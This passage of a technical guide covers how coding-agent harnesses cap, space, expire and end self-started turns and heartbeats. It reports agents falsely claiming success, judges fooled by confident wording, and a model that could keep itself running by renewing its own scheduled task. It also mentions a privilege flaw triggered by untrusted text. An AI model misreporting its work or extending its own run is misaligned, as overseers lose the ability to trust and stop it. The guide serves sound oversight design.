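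The study's numbers won't apply to newer models or to self-started turns, but its method probably will. A developer can record how many self-started turns past jobs needed, set an initial limit that covers most of the successful jobs, and allow an extension. The study extended the limit automatically, but for self-started turns, a person can review the work before granting the extension.

A second number comes from the loss the developer is willing to accept. If the most expensive turn costs $0.66 and the developer accepts a loss of $5 per absence, N can be at most 7. If each turn may also post a comment and more than four repeated comments would annoy the team, N should be 4. If past jobs usually needed more turns than this allows, making each turn cheaper or less public is more sensible than raising N.

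### False stops

A false stop happens when the counter blocks useful work. Suppose another pull request needs nine turns that each fix a real problem. With N = 5, the developer starts the first turn, the agent starts the next five, and the harness holds the seventh. If the developer replies "continue" a minute later, the work is delayed by only that minute. If the developer left at 6 p.m. and the stop came at 7:12, the work waits almost 14 hours, until the developer returns the next morning.

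Frequent false stops can also make the limit useless, because people tend to raise a limit that keeps interrupting them. Some will write a script that types "continue", which the harness then records as input from a person. A phone notification to the developer, with the harness's summary and a button to allow five more turns, would remove much of the temptation to raise or bypass the limit.

A cap on consecutive self-started turns is almost bound to cause false stops with heartbeats, because they repeat without a message from a person. OpenClaw's default heartbeat fires every 30 minutes, so with N = 5, the harness would block the sixth heartbeat three hours after the person's last message. A monitoring agent is supposed to run while nobody is there, so an expiry date or a cap on total runs suits it better. The harness can count heartbeats separately, but any further turns they lead to should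 count toward the ordinary limit.

### Limiting the work inside each turn

A wake-up counter can't stop a loop inside a single turn, and the accounting agent probably got into that kind of loop. Each turn therefore needs its own cap on model calls, and preferably on time and money too.

In Anthropic's agent toolkit, the optional `maxTurns` field in an agent's definition caps the number of round trips to the model. Because of its name, a developer could easily mistake it for a limit on self-started turns. GitHub's documentation also uses "turn" for a single model call, so it is worth checking what a setting counts before relying on it.

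A timeout may not stop an agent that keeps producing output. By default, hyperhive ends a turn after 600 seconds without output, but each new line restarts the clock. This catches a stalled connection but not an agent that keeps printing the same error. An agent can also overrun its budget if the harness checks it too rarely. Tilth checks its token and time limits only between tasks, so a single task can run well past them before the limit on iterations per task stops it.

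Tilth also stops the run after three empty responses in a row. A token budget can't replace this count, because a faulty model service may return empty responses that use no tokens, and the agent could then retry forever without spending any of its budget.

Together, the two caps limit how much work one message from the developer can trigger. If N is 5 and each turn allows 50 model calls, the limit is six turns and 300 calls in that session. Sub-agents can add to this total unless their calls count toward the same cap.

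## Waiting until the agent and the user are idle

A wake-up counter limits how many turns an agent starts on its own, but not when it starts them. A heartbeat that fires just as the developer sends a correction can cause trouble even if it is the first one. Many harnesses therefore hold triggers until the agent or the user is idle, but the definition of "idle" varies by tool.

### Two meanings of idle

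A session is idle when no turn is running and no input is waiting, so a trigger that requires an idle session can fire a second after the last turn ends. A user counts as idle after doing nothing for a set time, usually several hours.

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical pull request pushes a change at 6:02 p.m. and ends its turn. The session is then idle, although the developer is probably still at the desk reading the result. If the developer sends a last message at 6:10 and goes home, a harness that requires two hours without a message before acting won't act until 8:10.

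Tools mostly use session idleness to decide when to continue a task. They use longer inactivity for maintenance, such as tidying the agent's memory.

### The Codex Goals gate

OpenAI added goals to Codex in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls the feature OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", a simple script that gives an agent the same prompt over and over. With a Codex goal, however, the harness runs a series of checks after each turn and starts another turn only if all of them pass.

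OpenAI describes most of these checks in its guide. 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, and luna-shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, trace them through the source code and add some details. Codex continues a goal only if:

1. No turn is running in the thread, which is Codex's name for a session.
2. No message from the person is waiting.
3. No other work is waiting, such as a mailbox message that would start a turn of its own.
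4. The goal is active, so nobody has paused it and the model hasn't marked it complete or blocked.
5. The thread isn't in plan mode, in which Codex proposes work without carrying it out.
6. The goal is within its token budget, and the account is within its usage limit.
7. The last automatic turn made at least one tool call.

The first three checks ensure that a turn starts only when the agent and the user are idle. The plan-mode check prevents the agent from starting work on the goal when a developer has asked only for a plan.

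A message could still arrive between the checks and the start of the turn. According to 60ke's reading of the code, Codex narrows that gap. The harness takes a lock so that only one continuation can be under way, runs the checks, reserves the next turn, and then confirms that the goal is still current before it adds the continuation prompt. If the developer has replaced the goal, the harness drops the continuation.

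The tool-call check is a simple no-progress check, a rule that stops or suppresses further turns when recent ones changed nothing. If an automatic turn produces only text, such as "I'll keep working on this", Codex suppresses the next one. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) lists three things that lift the suppression: a user action, a tool call, or an outside change to the goal. A tool call can only happen inside a turn, so while automatic turns are suppressed, something other than the goal usually has to start that turn.

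Claude Code has a similar rule for goals, but it allows several turns in a row without tool use, according to Anthropic. The harness then pauses its checks, leaving the goal set, and resumes them after the person's next prompt.

Neither these two rules nor Claude Code's limit on Stop hooks will stop an agent that keeps rerunning the tests, because each run is a tool call. Vaughan (2026) warns in *Goal Mode* that a vague goal such as "Make this codebase better" can send Codex through unrelated files for hours. These limits would not stop that either, because editing a file is also a tool call.

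The blocked state could help here, but it depends on the model's judgement. Under the continuation prompt, as 60ke quotes it, the model should mark a goal blocked only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive goal turns. An agent that recognizes the expired password would therefore stop after about three turns, but one that mistakes the failure for a temporary network fault each time might not regard itself as blocked.

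patleeman concludes that a Codex goal doesn't really loop, because each automatic turn needs a separate explicit trigger, such as someone reopening the thread. OpenAI's guide contradicts this. The end of a turn is enough to bring the harness back to the checks, so a goal can run for many turns without any outside event.

### When a Codex goal runs out of budget

When a goal reaches its token budget, the harness marks the goal as budget-limited and inserts a prompt telling the model to start no new substantive work, summarize its progress and name the next useful step. After that, the harness starts no more turns automatically.

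OpenAI keeps this state separate from "complete". In luna-shi's example, the goal is to bring a checkout page's response time below 120 milliseconds. If the budget runs out when the response time is 130 milliseconds, the agent has made progress but hasn't met the goal. A script that treats every stopped goal as finished would report this one as a success.

According to 60ke, the harness counts tokens after each tool call, so the last step can exceed the budget. In 60ke's small simulation, a goal with a budget of 5,000 tokens stopped at 5,600. The harness can block the next turn, but the current one ends only when the model follows the instruction to wrap up. The budget is optional, and a goal without one can continue until the account reaches its usage limit.

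A paused goal may not stay paused. In the April 2026 version of Codex that patleeman describes, interrupting the agent paused the goal, but reopening the thread reactivated it. The harness could then start an automatic turn as soon as the thread was idle. OpenAI's guide says only that resuming a thread can restore the objective "when appropriate", so it is worth testing a pause in the installed version before relying on it.

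### Triggers that arrive while the agent is busy

The harness checks a Codex goal only after a turn ends, so the goal can't arrive in the middle of a turn, whereas a timer can easily come due during one.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's scheduler checks for due tasks every second and queues them at low priority. A task's prompt waits until the current turn ends. If a task comes due several times during one long turn, it runs once. If the session wasn't running, a restored recurring task skips the runs it missed and waits for its next due time.

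Hermes also waits for an idle session and handles any queued message from the person first. It treats missed heartbeats slightly differently after a restart. Nous Research says several missed intervals produce one heartbeat, even if the program wasn't running during them. The timer restarts whenever a heartbeat fires or the person resumes a paused one, so a heartbeat paused overnight doesn't fire immediately when resumed.

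Hermes's messaging gateway also checks each heartbeat again just before the agent runs. If the person has reset the conversation or switched to another in the meantime, the gateway doesn't carry the old instruction into the current conversation. Without this second check, an instruction such as "keep checking the deployment" could appear in a conversation about something else.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* defines "busy" more broadly. A scheduled heartbeat won't run while the same agent is replying in any session, while the main queue or any automation has work, or while the session it would use is busy. In these cases, OpenClaw skips a heartbeat with no event attached until its next scheduled time, but retries a wake-up that carries an event, such as a finished job.

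| Trigger | If it comes due during a turn | After several missed times |
|---|---|---|
| Codex goal | The harness checks it after the turn | Nothing accumulates |
| Claude Code scheduled task | It waits for the turn to end | It fires once |
| Hermes heartbeat | It waits for the session to be idle | It fires once |
| OpenClaw plain heartbeat | It skips to the next scheduled time | It fires at the next free scheduled time |

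OpenClaw can also restrict heartbeats to active hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. in a given time zone. At the default interval of 30 minutes, that allows 26 heartbeats a day instead of 48. Active hours are a guess about when someone will be around to read an alert, and OpenClaw applies them even when the guess is wrong.

Active hours don't apply to background commands that finish on OpenClaw's own machine, because these go through the ordinary reply queue. A job that finishes at 3 a.m. can start a turn then. Setting the heartbeat interval to zero doesn't prevent this, because it turns off only the recurring heartbeat. To stop these completion turns, the developer has to set `tools.exec.notifyOnExit` to `false`.

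### How a backlog grows

Suppose a timer fires every 10 minutes and each turn takes 25 minutes. On average, 2.5 triggers arrive during a turn, and the harness uses one of them to start the next turn. If it keeps the rest in a queue, the queue grows by 1.5 triggers per turn. In general, if a turn takes D minutes and the timer fires every T minutes, with D longer than T, the queue grows by D/T − 1 triggers per turn.

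After a day, 144 triggers have arrived and the agent has finished about 58 turns, so about 86 triggers are waiting. If the developer then cancels the timer but leaves the queue, the agent will keep working for another 36 hours. Most of those turns would check for news that an earlier turn had already reported.

Coalescing means replacing several missed wake-ups with one. In this example, the two or three triggers that arrive during a turn become a single trigger, so the queue never holds more than one. The harness can also do this without a queue by storing one "due" flag for each timer, because setting the flag twice has the same effect as setting it once.

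Coalescing doesn't give the agent a rest, though. One merged trigger is waiting at the end of every 25-minute turn, so the next turn starts immediately and the agent still takes about 58 turns a day. The number falls if the harness handles missed times differently:

| Rule after a 25-minute turn | Gap before the next turn | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fire the merged trigger at once | None | 58 |
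| Skip to the next scheduled time | 5 minutes | 48 |
| Restart the 10-minute timer when the turn ends | 10 minutes | 41 |

Claude Code and Hermes follow the first rule, and OpenClaw follows the second for plain heartbeats. For non-urgent checks, restarting the timer when the turn ends seems best, because it always leaves a gap in which the user can send a message.

OpenClaw also makes such a backlog less likely by limiting the length of heartbeat turns. Unless the developer sets a different timeout, it aborts a scheduled heartbeat turn after ten minutes, or after one interval if that is shorter. With the default timeout, a heartbeat turn can't last longer than the interval between heartbeats, although a long turn that the person started still can.

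Merging triggers is safe only when they are interchangeable. Three requests to check the pull request can be merged because one check satisfies all of them. But "test A failed" and "test B failed" are different facts, and if the harness keeps only the latest, the failure of test A may never reach the agent. The harness should pass both to the model in one turn.

OpenClaw collects notices about other sessions for up to 20 seconds and handles those for the same recipient in one turn, with every notice included. It doesn't discard a job's completion notice just because the text matches an earlier one, since the same job may have finished twice.

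### Why idleness doesn't limit the number of turns

A session becomes idle after every turn. If each turn takes two minutes and the next trigger is ready at once, an idle-only trigger fires 720 times a day. Those turns interrupt nothing, but at the $0.30 per turn assumed earlier, they cost $216 a day.

OpenClaw's rate guards don't change this result. For event wake-ups that go through the heartbeat system, OpenClaw requires 30 seconds between starts and pauses after five starts within a minute. Two-minute turns start too far apart to trigger either limit. A wake-up counter with a limit of five would stop the loop after ten minutes.

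Until recently, Claude Code had an idle-only trigger without a cap. When a goal's turn ends while a background command is still running, the harness doesn't evaluate the goal until a later turn ends with no background work running. If the command delays this evaluation for 30 minutes, the harness starts a turn in the idle session so that Claude can check whether the command is stuck. The harness starts further check-ins at longer intervals.

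Before version 2.1.246, Claude Code did not limit the number of these check-ins. If a command hung at 6 p.m. on Friday, the schedule allowed about 32 check-ins by 9 a.m. on Monday. Claude Code still waits for an idle session before each check-in, but it now allows only three per goal between the person's prompts. The third includes a notice that check-ins are paused.

Codex goals have a related problem when there is nothing to do but wait. Suppose the developer gives Codex the goal of getting the pull request's tests to pass. Codex pushes a fix and ends its turn, and the tests start running, which takes twelve minutes. The thread is idle, the goal is active and the last turn made tool calls, so the harness immediately starts another turn.

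If Codex checks the test server in each two-minute turn, it uses six turns to wait for one result. If it only writes that it is waiting, the no-tool-call rule suppresses the next turn, and the goal may stay idle after the tests finish. Marking the goal blocked would also stop the checking, but someone would have to notice the test result and restart the goal.

*Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, proposes letting Codex register a signal and suspend its task until the signal arrives or a timeout expires. The signal could be a new file, a finished command or a set time. In the post's example, Codex waits up to two hours for a file.

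For goals, the simplest version would add a "waiting" state, which the harness treats as paused until a stored time or event makes the goal active again. The harness should save this state to disk, or a restart could leave the goal waiting for an event that has already happened. A timeout is just as important, because a crashed test server may never send a result.

A waiting state would prevent the six wasted turns, but the expired password could still keep the agent running all night, taking one turn for each test result.

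### Triggers that never fire

An idle-only trigger can also wait forever, which programmers call starvation. If the developer talks to the agent all afternoon, or an active goal fills every gap between messages, a low-priority heartbeat that checks the backups may not get a turn. Because the agent is busy and appears to be working normally, nobody notices that the checks have stopped.

A rule that skips a scheduled turn whenever the session is busy is especially likely to keep that turn from ever running. Suppose an OpenClaw heartbeat is due on the hour and half hour, and another automation starts at the same times and runs for five minutes. The heartbeat may be skipped every time, even though the session is free for most of the day. A trigger that waits for the current turn to end can fire the first time the session is free.

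In OpenClaw, a heartbeat never runs if its active hours start and end at the same time, because the window is empty. A developer who enters midnight for both, intending the heartbeat to run all day, turns it off instead. The correct all-day setting is 00:00 to 24:00.

The harness can record when each trigger last ran and alert a person if too many intervals have passed. Letting an overdue trigger interrupt the current turn would remove the protection that waiting for idleness provides. A separate session is better for checks that can't wait. `hermes cron` starts a new session for each run, so the check can run while the conversation is busy, but the new session doesn't include the conversation's earlier messages.

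### Collisions with someone who is typing

The harness usually can't detect a message until the user sends it. Suppose a developer starts typing "don't push that, the customer wants the old version" at 6:40:00. At 6:40:20, the session is still idle and the queue is empty, so a heartbeat starts a turn. The developer presses Enter at 6:40:45, but the message has to wait while the agent pushes the change.

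Putting the person's messages first doesn't help here, because there was no message when the harness checked. A lock prevents two parts of the program from starting turns at once, but it doesn't help either, because the developer's unfinished sentence isn't in the program's queue.

The harness can reduce the chance that the agent starts a turn while the user is typing. It can treat a half-written message in its own input box as activity, though it usually can't detect one in a separate chat app. It can also wait perhaps a minute after each turn, since people often reply soon after reading a result. Most usefully, it can let a new message interrupt a self-started turn, which limits the damage even when the harness misses that the user is typing.

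The gap after a turn matters when a harness retries quickly. If it retries a delayed heartbeat every second, the heartbeat starts almost as soon as the agent has answered the person, which is when the person is most likely to write back. If the heartbeat then holds the session for ten minutes, the agent seems to have stopped responding. Waiting for the next scheduled time, as OpenClaw now does for plain heartbeats, mostly avoids this.

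### The OpenClaw heartbeat that stopped itself

Idle checks often rely on a timestamp for the last activity, and that timestamp can go wrong. *Heartbeat Death Loop* (2026) describes an OpenClaw bug that silenced an agent's heartbeats for more than 64 hours. The page is an automatic summary of community discussions, so its diagnosis of the code deserves some caution, but the sequence it describes makes sense:

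1. A heartbeat ran without a configured destination for its reply. The model answered with the standard acknowledgement that nothing needed attention.
2. The harness recorded that acknowledgement as a reply awaiting delivery, before the code that normally removes acknowledgements had run.
3. At the next heartbeat, the harness tried to deliver the reply to a placeholder destination called "heartbeat". No messaging channel had that name, so the delivery failed without an error message.
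4. The failed attempt still set the session's last-updated time to the present.
5. The harness then checked whether it was safe to run the heartbeat. Its rule was to skip if a reply was pending and the session had changed within the last 30 seconds. Both were true, so it skipped.

The next attempt repeated the last three steps. The interval was an hour, which should have left plenty of time for the 30-second wait, but each failed delivery reset the clock just before the check. The page shows a session with 64 delivery attempts and no recorded error. OpenClaw's diagnostic commands also reported no problems.

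The underlying mistake was using one timestamp to track both when the harness changed the record and when someone used the session. A failed delivery is evidence only that the harness changed the record. The proposed fixes include ignoring empty acknowledgements, recording failed deliveries as errors, and having the diagnostic command warn about any reply pending for more than an hour.

According to the page, deleting only the pending flag wouldn't have worked, because the placeholder destination would have stayed in the session and restarted the cycle. The suggested workaround was to stop OpenClaw, delete the whole session entry and start again. A test in a fresh session would have missed the bug, because the destination was added only after the first heartbeat.

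OpenClaw decides whether an idle session has expired based on the time of the last real message from a user or channel, which heartbeat replies don't change. This is safer for any rule that waits for a person to be inactive. If heartbeats counted as activity, a session with a heartbeat every 30 minutes would never reach a two-hour threshold.

### Maintenance during long inactivity

Hermes, Gemini CLI and Codex all do some background work only when there has been no activity for hours. They use the times of past chats to estimate whether a person is at the computer, because none of them detects this directly.

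Nous Research's *Curator* describes a maintenance pass for skills, instructions that the agent Hermes has written and saved for itself while solving problems. The pass archives skills that have gone unused for a long time. It runs only if the last pass was at least seven days ago and the agent has been idle for at least two hours.

When Hermes runs as a server, it counts the two hours from its startup or the latest chat activity in the same user profile, whichever is more recent. Closing a session doesn't erase that time. A running turn delays the pass, but an unused open window doesn't. On a new installation, Hermes waits seven days before the first pass so the user has time to protect any skills they want to keep.

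*Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The feature searches old sessions for facts and procedures worth remembering. A session qualifies if it has been idle for at least three hours and contains at least ten user messages.

Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex waits to avoid summarizing work still in progress. The default wait is six hours, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives an allowed range of one to 48 hours.

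| Tool | What has to be inactive | For how long | When the harness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | The agent | 2 hours | At the start of a command-line session and during regular housekeeping |
| Gemini CLI | An old session | 3 hours | At the start of a session |
| Codex | An old thread | 6 hours | At the start of a new main session |

In Gemini CLI and Codex, the old session is idle, but the user may be active. Codex runs its memory process when a new main session starts, according to OpenAI's notes on the source code. Gemini CLI also does this work at startup. So the background work often begins just as someone starts using the agent, even with Codex's six-hour idle threshold.

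This timing creates some competition for model access, so Codex also checks the user's remaining allowance. By default, it skips memory work if less than 25% is left. That seems a sensible addition to any idle rule, because a returning user will want the allowance more than an organized agent memory.

The same background job can also run twice at once. Gemini CLI uses a lock file so that only one copy of the program extracts memories at a time. In Hermes, several independent servers for the same profile can still read the time of the last pass simultaneously and each start a new one. Checking whether a pass is due and claiming it should be a single operation, as should checking and claiming a wake-up against a counter.

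### Changes that nobody is watching

An agent that works during inactivity can make mistakes when nobody is there to notice them. A bad change to its memory can also outlast the session that caused it. Alpha Insights, a small blog, points out that bad instructions do more damage when an agent can write skills and run them later.

OSV's *CVE-2026-43578* (2026) records a flaw that waiting for idleness would not have prevented. In some OpenClaw versions, untrusted text from a finished background command could leave a heartbeat run with more privileges than intended.

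The tools partly address the objection by restricting what the background work can do. By default, the Hermes pass makes no model calls, and it moves skills to an archive instead of deleting them, so the user can restore them. A more extensive pass, in which a model merges and rewrites skills, typically takes 50 to 100 model calls and is off unless the user turns it on.

Hermes also offers a dry run that reports what a pass would do, takes a snapshot before a rewriting pass, and logs changes so that the user can reverse each one separately. Alpha Insights regards such controls as a sign that Hermes's developers take the risk seriously. The controls make recovery easier, but someone still has to notice the problem.

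That may take longer than the backups last. Hermes keeps two snapshots by default, so with weekly rewriting passes, the snapshot needed to undo a mistake can be gone in about two weeks. The log may still contain the change, but Hermes continues even if it fails to write a log entry, and it eventually deletes old entries to save space. By then the agent may also have followed the altered skill many times, and restoring the file won't undo those actions.

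Gemini CLI is stricter. Its background agent can write only drafts, which wait in an inbox until the user approves or discards them. Drafts in the inbox don't affect later sessions, so it matters little whether anyone was watching when the model wrote them, provided the user reads them before pressing "apply".

Codex is less strict, since it writes memories to local files without asking for approval each time. Users can inspect those files and keep particular threads from being used for memories. They can also turn on a setting, off by default, that excludes every thread that used web search or other outside sources. This would remove an easy route for a stranger's text to reach the agent's memory.

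An idle threshold and a log are probably enough for reversible housekeeping, such as moving unused files to an archive. Changes to the instructions for later sessions should go through an inbox like Gemini CLI's, and so should outside actions such as email. The agent can draft an email at 3 a.m. and hold it until someone has read it.

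## Spacing, expiring and ending repeated wake-ups

A harness needs separate limits on how close together wake-ups can come and how long they can go on, because waiting for an idle session limits neither. It also needs a way to end them early when the work is finished or stuck.

### Choosing the interval

A minimum interval limits how fast a loop can spend money, and a maximum interval limits how long a change can go unnoticed. The minimum varies widely, even within one company's products. In Claude Code, `/loop` can run every minute, but Anthropic requires at least an hour between scheduled runs of routines, which are saved agent tasks that run on its servers. The minimum for Hermes's `/loop` command is 30 seconds, according to Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*. Trinity, a platform that runs agent loops on a server, allows runs with no gap between them, according to its guide *Sequential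 Agent Loops*.

| Loop | Shortest interval | What ends a forgotten loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/loop` | 1 minute | Expiry after seven days |
| Claude Code routine | 1 hour | Nothing, until a person turns it off |
| Hermes `/loop` | 30 seconds | A default cap of 100 wake-ups |
| Trinity loop | No gap | A required cap of at most 100 runs |

At the $0.30 per turn assumed earlier, a forgotten one-minute loop in Claude Code could cost about $3,024 before it expires, while the Hermes and Trinity loops would stop at $30. But a Hermes loop that wakes every two hours could run for more than eight days before it reaches its cap. It makes sense to set both a cap on the number of wake-ups, to limit the cost of loops with short intervals, and an expiry date, to limit how long loops with long intervals can run.

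The person, the model or a fixed rule can set the delay. A person can set it well when the work follows an outside schedule, and Anthropic advises matching the interval to how often the watched thing changes. A model can base the delay on what it has just read. If the log shows that the tests on the hypothetical pull request take twelve minutes, the model can sleep for thirteen and wake up once. But it can also misread the log and choose a bad delay, such as one minute. A fixed rule avoids that error but doesn't account for how long the tests take.

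The actual interval may differ from the requested one. Anthropic says that Claude Code delays most recurring tasks by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes, so that many sessions don't call its servers at the same moment. A check set for every hour on the hour may run as late as half past. Claude Code instead starts five-minute tasks 15 seconds early, because the prompt cache would expire after a full five minutes.

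### Claude Code's self-paced loop

In a self-paced `/loop`, which Claude schedules itself, each of the harness's rules catches a different kind of forgotten or broken loop.

| Rule | Loop it catches | Loop it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least one minute | Claude keeps wanting to check again at once | Claude checks every minute for days |
| Delay of at most one hour | Claude would put off the next check for days | Claude wakes every hour for nothing |
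| Explicit stop call | Claude sees that the work is finished | Claude wrongly thinks that work remains |
| One fallback wake-up after about 20 minutes | Claude forgets to reschedule or stop | Claude reschedules every time |
| Expiry after seven days | The developer forgets the loop | The loop does its damage within a week |
| At most 50 scheduled tasks per session | Wake-ups keep creating new tasks | A single task keeps recurring |

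The fallback keeps a self-paced loop running if Claude misses one tool call, but the loop soon ends if Claude keeps missing them. A fixed-interval loop keeps firing even when Claude neglects it, so the self-paced default is safer for work that nobody is watching.

The seven days start when the task is created. When they end, the task fires one last time and then deletes itself. Anthropic tells developers who need longer to cancel the task and create it again. Claude has the tools to do this too, so the model could keep itself running by renewing its own task. To enforce a firm expiry date, a harness should give the replacement task the original date or let only a person renew the task.

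Whether a loop keeps running depends on how the developer leaves the session. Closing the terminal stops scheduled tasks, but moving the session to the background keeps `/loop` running. Detaching from a background session by pressing Ctrl+C twice also leaves a self-paced loop running, unless the developer presses Esc first. If a background session's process is down when the next wake-up comes due, for example after a crash, the self-paced loop stops and a notice appears in the transcript after the restart. Resuming a session restores unexpired fixed-interval tasks but not self-paced loops, so a developer who relies on `/loop` should check that it is still there after a restart. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` turns off all scheduling of this kind.

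### Back-off in Hermes

Back-off means lengthening the wait between wake-ups while nothing changes. A self-paced loop in Hermes starts with a one-minute delay. While the agent's replies stay the same, the harness doubles the delay to 2, 4 and 8 minutes, then holds it at 15. When a reply differs from the last one, the harness resets the delay to one minute.

On a day when nothing changes, the loop with back-off wakes at 0, 1, 3 and 7 minutes, and then every 15 minutes from minute 15 to minute 1,425. That makes 99 wake-ups, compared with 1,440 for a loop that fires every minute. At $0.30 each, the quiet day costs $29.70 instead of $432. In practice, the default cap of 100 wake-ups would pause the one-minute loop after about 100 minutes, well before it cost $432, while the loop with back-off can run all day just under the cap.

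Back-off makes the agent notice results later. If the twelve-minute tests start when the loop does, the agent finds the result at minute 15, on its fifth wake-up. If it checked every minute, it would find the result at minute 12, on its thirteenth. With doubling, the delay in noticing a change is never much longer than the time already spent waiting, and here the ceiling also keeps it below 15 minutes.

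Hermes compares replies by computing a digest, a short fingerprint of the text, after ignoring timestamps. This needs no model call, but it detects changes in wording, not in the situation being reported. "Tests still running" and "The tests are still running" have different digests, so an agent that varies its phrasing keeps waking every minute even when nothing has changed. Conversely, if the agent answers "still failing" each time while the number of failures climbs from 3 to 300, the loop slows down even though someone should look. Asking the agent for a fixed phrase when nothing has changed, and for the actual numbers otherwise, would help with both problems.

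### No-progress checks that stop a loop

Trinity responds more drastically to the same signal, by default stopping a loop after three identical responses in a row. A developer can raise the threshold or set it to 0 to turn the check off. A failed run that Trinity tolerates between two identical responses doesn't reset the count. The check catches only exact repeats, and according to the guide, it's up to a person to notice near-identical ones.

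The check can also stop a loop that is only waiting. One example in the guide polls a deployment every two minutes for up to an hour and keeps the default threshold. If the agent replies "still deploying" in the same words three times, the loop ends after about four minutes. A back-off rule triggered by the same replies would only delay the next check. For a polling loop, the developer should raise the threshold, or disable the check and rely on the run cap.

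Cloudflare, which hosts agents on its servers, measures time and output. A server can shut down in the middle of a turn, for instance when a developer deploys new code. As Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* explains, the harness then saves the partial answer and schedules a continuation or a retry. Such recoveries could repeat indefinitely, so Cloudflare limits them in several ways:

- It gives up after five minutes without forward progress. Each attempt that makes progress restarts the clock.
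- It allows ten attempts, and progress resets this count too.
- It stops a turn that is still progressing after 1,000 units of work, where a unit is roughly a piece of text or a tool call.

The last limit covers the main weakness of the other two, which is that any new output counts as progress, even if an agent only keeps writing "network fault, retrying". According to an earlier version of Cloudflare's documentation, there was no work cap by default and "duration is not a bound", so a busy but useless turn could keep recovering unless the developer added a limit. Cloudflare's release notes show that it had also dropped a limit on the total length of a recovery. This protects long, healthy turns but makes the work cap more important.

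Measuring time has the opposite weakness, because a long wait looks like being stuck. A recovered turn that waits twelve minutes for the test server without producing anything could outlast the five-minute window. Cloudflare's harness suspends all of these limits while a turn waits for a person's approval or answer, which is safe because the waiting turn makes no model calls. The same idea could work for tests and deployments if the agent registered what it was waiting for and a deadline.

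A better no-progress check would be based on results instead of words or activity. For the pull request, the harness could compare the failing tests and error messages from one wake-up to the next, with timestamps removed. With the expired password, the third identical result would arrive at 6:36 p.m., and the harness could stop the wake-ups then, even if the agent had rewritten the code differently each time.

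Even this check will sometimes be wrong. A large rewrite may leave the same tests failing for hours before they all pass, and an unreliable test can make a stuck agent seem to be making progress. An attacker who can alter the test results can cause either error. It therefore seems best to have the check pause the loop and notify someone, and to keep a cap for the stuck loops it misses.

### Polling and waiting for events

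An agent can wait for an event instead of polling (repeatedly checking whether something has changed). Claude Code's Monitor tool makes this possible for things that don't send notifications. Claude writes a small script that watches, say, the test server, and the harness passes each line the script prints to the model. Anthropic (2026) presents the tool as a way for a self-paced loop to "skip polling altogether". The script still polls, but it uses almost no compute compared with running the model.

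Each watch has a deadline, which Anthropic sets at 5 minutes by default and 30 at most. When the deadline passes, the watch ends and Claude gets one notice, so that it can start another watch. With the default deadline, Claude would get notices five and ten minutes into the twelve-minute tests and the result at twelve, which is as many interruptions as polling every five minutes. If Claude asks for a 15-minute deadline, it gets only the result.

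The deadline is still useful because an event may never arrive. The script may crash or the test server may lose the job, and the agent can't tell either failure from a test that is still running. Polling is less prone to this problem because each check reads the current state. With little extra compute, the agent can wait for the event and also schedule an infrequent check, perhaps once an hour.

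An event source can also fire too often. If a script prints every line of a busy log, each line becomes an event, so the script should print only when the status changes. Anthropic requires approved channels, which push in outside events such as chat messages, to keep a list of permitted senders and silently drop everyone else's messages. The list limits who can start a turn but not how many turns a permitted sender can start.

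Routines have the widest range of limits on events. A developer can restrict a GitHub trigger to certain branches, labels or authors. Anthropic also caps GitHub events per hour, for each routine and each account, and limits runs per day. The caps matter because each matching event starts its own session. Thirty updates to a pull request in one morning could start thirty sessions covering much the same code.

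Anthropic drops excess events instead of holding them, so an event reporting an important failure may be lost. This is another reason for a slow scheduled check. If an organization has turned on usage credits, its routines can continue past the daily cap at metered prices, so the cap no longer limits spending.

A filter can also stop a routine from triggering itself. A routine that runs on every update to a pull request and pushes its own fixes could start another run with each push. Requiring a label on the pull request prevents this, provided that the routine removes the label before it pushes and can't add it back.

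### The model's own "done" signal

The cheapest way to end a loop is for the model to report that the work is finished. Under Hermes's instructions, an agent that has finished its task, or finds that the task has become pointless, writes `LOOP_COMPLETE` as a separate last line. If the pull request merges after three wake-ups, this avoids up to 97 more under the default cap, saving up to $29.10. The user can also limit the number of wake-ups, as in `/loop 2m poll CI --times 30`, or add a stopping condition with `--until`. After each wake-up, the judge that Hermes uses for goals checks the agent's reply against that condition. If the judge decides the condition can't be met, the loop pauses and shows the reason.

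Models often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by reporting a refund that wasn't in the database. Across all tasks, this happened in 616 runs, about 6% of the total. In a second benchmark with older models, the agent reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that Advani analyzed.

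Adding a judge may not help much. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges took confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Newer judges may do better, but `--until` still calls for care because its judge also works from the agent's reply.

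Other benchmarks show that the signal can be premature or missing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long command-line tasks, most failures were timeouts. But agents also ended 124 runs before time ran out, and some of them had completed much of the task but stopped without a proper final check. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested ten models on tasks in a physical or simulated environment. In 65% to 88% of the false reports of success, the agent had made no progress. In other runs, the agent reached the goal but never reported it, so in a loop it would continue until a limit stopped it.

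A run cap or an expiry date will end the loop if the agent never sends its stop signal, but it doesn't help if the agent sends the signal too early. To prevent early stops, Trinity's guide recommends tying the signal to evidence, such as passing test output, since models tend to overrate their own work. A mechanical check by the harness, like the one Hermes allows for goals, is a stronger safeguard. Trinity looks for its stop marker anywhere in the response, so an agent that quotes the marker while explaining why it can't stop yet will end the loop by accident. Requiring the marker on a separate line, as Hermes does, makes this less likely.

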